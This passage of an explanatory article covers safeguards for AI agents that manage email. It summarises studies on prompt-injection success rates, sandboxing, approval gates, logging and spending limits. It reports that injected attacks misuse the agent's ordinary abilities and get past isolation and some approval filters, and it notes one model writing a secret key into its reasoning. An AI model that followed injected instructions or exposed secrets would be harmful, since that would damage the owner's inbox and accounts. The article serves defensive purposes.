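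This warning is about people using K3 to harm others, and is little evidence of whether K2.6 can safely manage someone's email. K3 also completed fewer steps of the simulated attack than the leading US models, averaging 17 compared with their 28.5. Open weights partly address concerns about Chinese hosting, such as those the think tank IAPS raised about Kimi Claw, because users can run K2.6 elsewhere. Concerns about the model's own behaviour remain, because moving it to another host doesn't change its weights.

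### Safeguards and how well they work

Limiting the agent's access is the best first step. An owner can give it a separate email address, forward only the messages it needs, and let it read the calendar but not edit it. A successful prompt injection then can't delete the owner's real inbox. *ASTELD* found that attacks rarely succeed without outside tools, which supports this approach, although an agent with no tools would be useless as an assistant.

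Isolating the agent's computer is not enough to prevent attacks. Wei and colleagues also ran Sonnet 4.6 in NemoClaw, Nvidia's version of OpenClaw with restricted file and network access. Attacks succeeded 45.8% of the time, compared with 40.0% in ordinary OpenClaw. The restrictions probably did not help because many of the attacks misused things the agent had to be able to do, such as drafting an email.

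Approval before risky actions has produced mixed results. Zhao and colleagues combined a filter on incoming text with a check that allows each tool call, blocks it or refers it to a person. With GPT-5.3-Codex, this stopped every harmful action in their tests and interrupted only 1% of 899 tool calls in ordinary work. At that rate, an agent that makes three calls per half-hourly heartbeat would be interrupted about 1.4 times a day, which most owners could tolerate. But the researchers designed the defence around their own attacks and caution against treating it as general protection.

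Shan and colleagues had less success. Their approval system used a list of safe commands, 35 patterns for spotting dangerous ones and a check of the agent's intent. It raised the share of attacks blocked from 17–83%, depending on the model, to 19–92%. A person can refuse only the actions that the software flags as risky and sends for approval.

A simpler rule is to require approval for every deletion, payment, message to a new recipient and change to a skill, without judging which ones look suspicious. The framework should enforce this rule, because an instruction in the chat can disappear, as Yue's apparently did. If nobody answers, the action should stay on hold. This makes the agent less autonomous. Moonshot hasn't disclosed whether people approved any actions during its five-day run.

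Logs help an owner find out what happened, but how much they show depends on the agent's tools. If an agent deletes messages with a dedicated email tool, the log can show each deletion and whether the owner approved it. *Holding Agents Accountable with Verifiable Agent Insurance* explains that if the agent uses the command line instead, the log may show only an unapproved command and not which emails were deleted. Logs also need protection because they can contain secrets. In Ubicloud's tests, DeepSeek V4 Pro gave a harmless answer but wrote out a secret key in its reasoning, which some frameworks record.

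A spending limit caps the losses when an attack or an ordinary loop traps an agent in repeated work. On Moonshot's API, a small balance with no automatic top-up acts as a limit. It has to be large enough for the agent's normal use, though. At the full input price, heartbeats that send the whole conversation every half hour would use up $20 in less than four and a half days, and the agent would then stop checking for anything.
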